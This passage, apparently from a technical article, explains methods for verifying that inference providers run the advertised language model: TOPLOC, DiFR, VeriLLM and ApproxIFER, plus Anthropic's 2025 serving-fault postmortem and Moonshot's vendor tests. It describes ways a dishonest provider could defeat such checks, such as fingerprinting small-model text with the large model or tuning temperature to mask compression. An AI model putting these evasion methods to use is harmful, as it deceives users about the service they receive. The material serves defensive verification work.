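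Smaller changes are harder to detect. In preliminary tests, 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic gave results so similar that the method might tell them apart only on matching hardware. Ong and colleagues also expect slight changes to the prompt or the parameters to be hard to detect. They warn that users might search for prompts that produce unusually large rounding errors, which could get an honest server rejected.

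A more serious weakness is that the fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote the text. A provider can generate an answer with a small model, then run the finished text through the large model once to produce valid fingerprints. Processing a finished text is often three to five times faster than writing it, so the provider would still save money.

### DiFR: reproducing the random choices

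*DiFR*, by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, describes a check on the choice of tokens itself. Many servers choose a token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total:

total = score + temperature × noise

The noise comes from a random number generator, and anyone who knows its starting value, the seed, can reproduce it. The checker runs the finished text through a trusted copy of the model, adds the same noise and works out which token the server should have chosen. At a temperature of 1, the totals might be:

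| Token | Score | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| know | 2.00 | 0.49 | 2.49 |
| have | 1.90 | 0.60 | 2.50 |
| think | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.60 |

The expected token is "have". If the server returned "know", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could explain. If it returned "think", the gap is 0.9, which is suspicious. Honest servers returned the expected token more than 98 percent of the time. Because a slightly misconfigured server often still does so 95 percent of the time, the checker averages the gaps over hundreds or thousands of tokens and compares the result with the range for honest servers.

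Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with about a million tokens for each configuration. The honest servers used different GPUs and split the model in different ways. The others used a compressed model, a compressed cache, a slightly wrong temperature or the wrong seed. For the hardest of the three models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the reported results correspond to these average detection rates when at most 1 percent of honest batches raise a false alarm:

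| Tokens checked | Model compressed to 4 bits | Cache compressed to 8 bits | Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59% | 8% | 0% |
| 300 | 95% | 18% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 44% | 0% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 86% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The check failed to detect servers using the wrong temperature because GPU differences among honest servers caused more variation than the wrong temperature did. When the checker used the same hardware and software as the server, it detected even this change within a few thousand tokens.

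A simpler check measures how likely the chosen tokens are and doesn't need the seed. But a provider can defeat it by running a compressed model and adjusting the temperature until the average likelihood looks normal. Under this attack, the simpler check did little better than guessing, while the check with shared randomness remained accurate.

Karvonen and colleagues also designed a fingerprint of the model's internal results, which sends less data than TOPLOC's. It detected 4-bit compression about 97 percent of the time from two tokens, again with at most 1 percent false alarms. Like TOPLOC, it doesn't check how the server chose the tokens.

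The shared-seed check requires the model's parameters, the provider's method for choosing tokens and a way to set the seed. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up serving in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. A user who asks for answers at temperature zero doesn't need a seed, but a dishonest provider could use the right model only for those requests.

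A November 2025 test at temperature zero covered five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to those of the uncompressed model, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit compression it advertised. The other three differed more. Two of them used an older prompt format with different built-in instructions, which probably explains much of the difference. Treating every difference as cheating would have meant accusing these two companies of using a worse model, when they may only have formatted the prompt differently.

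### When half the accused are innocent

A detection rate of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent sound good, but they can produce as many false accusations as correct ones. Suppose a network has 1,000 servers, of which 10 are bad:

bad servers accused = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

good servers accused = 990 × 0.01 = 9.9

About half of the roughly 19 accused servers are innocent. The share of false accusations rises as bad servers become rarer. If only one server in 1,000 were bad, more than nine in ten accusations would be false.

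A second test of the accused servers helps if its errors are independent of the first test's. In that case, it would leave about nine bad servers and, on average, 0.1 good ones. But a good server that failed because it uses unusual hardware or an old prompt format will probably fail again, so the second test should use a different method or a reference copy on the same hardware.

If a single failure is enough for punishment, regular testing makes an honest node more likely to be punished eventually. Yuan, Campoy and colleagues' design for Gaia pools the results every 12 hours, and a node flagged as an outlier may lose rewards or part of its deposit. If each round had a 1 percent false-alarm rate and the errors were independent, an honest node would have a 45 percent chance of at least one false accusation within 30 days, or 60 rounds.

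### VeriLLM: making the checkers prove their work

In an open network, the nodes that check answers may be dishonest or lazy too. *VeriLLM*, by Wang and colleagues, splits the model into segments and has a group of nodes serve each one. For every request, a publicly verifiable random draw picks one node in each group to do the work and several others to check it. The nodes receive the same kind of message for both jobs, so they can't easily work honestly only when they are checking.

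The working node signs a commitment to its segment's output. When the answer is complete, the checkers rerun the segment on all the tokens together, starting from the segment's recorded input rather than the user's prompt. An error in segment 2 therefore doesn't make segment 3 look faulty, and the check identifies both the segment where the error arose and the node that signed for that segment.

Each checker must commit to its results and verdict before seeing anyone else's. The system then draws random positions, and the checker must reveal its results at those positions. If a lazy checker invented its results and half of them were clearly wrong, it would have about a one in 1,000 chance of passing ten such tests.

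Wang and colleagues say checking takes about 1 percent of the work of writing the answer, and report a measured average of 0.78 percent. Their breakdown of a typical request gives a higher figure of about 2.6 percent, with 33 milliseconds for checking and 1,278 for writing the answer. Each additional checker repeats the check, but this is still far less work than having a second provider write the whole answer.

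There is little evidence on accuracy, and Wang and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. They ran one 7-billion-parameter model on an Apple M4 chip and an NVIDIA RTX 5090 and compared the internal results. Of 1,024 numbers compared, 30 had different exponents, and 170 did when one side used a compressed model. The proposed limit of 5 percent, or 51 numbers, separates the two cases. But another rule requires at least 80 percent of the numbers with matching exponents to be close in value, and the run without a compressed model reached only about 81 percent.

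The checkers of the last segment also verify that the final token is the most likely one. This check would wrongly flag an honest server that samples tokens at random, as most servers do. For the other tokens, VeriLLM compares only internal results, so it may have the same weakness as TOPLOC against text from a cheaper model.

Dishonest checkers can also outnumber honest ones. If 30 percent of nodes are dishonest, a random group of three checkers has a dishonest majority about 22 percent of the time. A server that loses the vote can appeal to a larger group, and with 15 checkers the chance of a dishonest majority falls to 5 percent. The appeal protects honest servers from false accusations, but a dishonest server that wins the first vote has no reason to appeal. In that case, Wang and colleagues would let a single honest checker submit a cryptographic proof of the error.

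### Mixing queries to find wrong answers

A main node that sends requests to several servers can also use the coding method from the straight-line example, where four nodes were enough to find two numbers and locate one wrong answer. Here, each server runs the model on a mixture of several users' queries. Suppose the code were exact and the model's output for a mixture of queries were the same mixture of their answers. Handling K queries with up to s bad servers would then take K + 2s servers, compared with K × (2s + 1) for full replication. For ten queries and two bad servers, that is 14 servers instead of 50. The main node would work out all ten answers and identify the bad servers as those whose results didn't fit.

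A neural network's answer to an average of several queries usually doesn't exactly match the average of its answers to each query. Suppose a model squares its input, and two users send 1 and 3. The correct answers are 1 and 9, which average 5. But an honest server that receives the average query, 2, returns 4. The main node has to accept some error to avoid accusing this server, so a dishonest server could make a small change within that margin without being detected.

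*ApproxIFER* (2021) chooses the mixtures so that the main node can recover approximate answers despite slow and Byzantine servers. It works with an existing model, whereas earlier methods trained an extra model to handle mixed queries. On three sets of small images, it improved accuracy by up to 58 percent over those methods. Approximate answers are often good enough for classifying images, where only the highest score matters. The approach is much less suited to language models, because written questions are harder to mix than images and a small error can change every word that follows.

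### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September of that year:

| Fault | Began | First fixed or reversed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long texts | 5 August | 4 September | Worse answers |
| A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips | 25 August | 2 September | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code |
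| A compiler error affecting the choice of tokens | 25–26 August | 4 September | The likeliest token sometimes dropped out of consideration |

The first fault initially affected 0.8 percent of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests increased that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in a conversation usually went to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

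Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), first reported on 12 September that engineers had identified the causes. Anthropic says its quality tests were too noisy and missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The first fault would have been hard to notice in a test of 1,000 questions, because only about eight would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if all eight answers were wrong, the score would have fallen by less than one percentage point, and chance alone typically moves a score of 80 percent by more than that.

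The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, so they couldn't easily examine the bad answers. The compiler error was especially hard to find because it occurred only with certain batch sizes and could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 had also hidden it until engineers removed the workaround in August.

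Removing one bad machine would not have fixed any of these three faults. In the first, the servers worked as Anthropic had configured them but received the wrong requests. The other two came from settings and software that many machines shared, so comparing those machines could have missed them.

A check against a separate reference copy might have found the compiler error sooner. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a similar bug in which the server ignored the model's scores for 1 percent of tokens and picked one of the top two at random. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap didn't reveal the bug, but they detected it reliably with 10,000 tokens when they counted only the very largest gaps. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and plans to run them continuously on the servers that customers use.

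### Moonshot's comparison of Kimi vendors

Moonshot AI publishes the parameters of its Kimi models, so other vendors can serve them too. *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), by Moonshot, says that Kimi K2's performance varied between vendors and that users had no easy way to check. Moonshot's test focuses on tool calls, which are a model's requests to run an outside program such as a search engine. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends each vendor the same prompts and compares its tool calls with those of Moonshot's own service. *DiFR* notes that some vendors' behaviour was only 61 to 72 percent similar to that of Moonshot's service.

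An honest vendor can do badly on this test. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Moonshot's service made 1,286 successful tool calls in the test, but the engineer's server made 218. The software had left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, inserted stray code into some prompts, and rejected tool calls whose labels differed slightly from the official format.

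Fixing the prompts raised successful calls to about 1,000. More than 300 attempts still failed, often because the model tried to use tools that weren't available for that request. Moonshot's own service has an extra component that prevents such calls, so a vendor with the right model and correct prompts could still score worse than Moonshot. A low score is therefore a reason to examine the server's software before accusing the vendor of using a cheaper model.

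Moonshot later expanded the test. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, it attributes many of the poor results users had reported to wrong settings for choosing tokens. The new version first checks whether a vendor enforces the right settings, then tests image processing, tool use, programming and long mathematical answers. The long answers can reveal cache errors and compression damage that short ones miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also gives vendors early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do.
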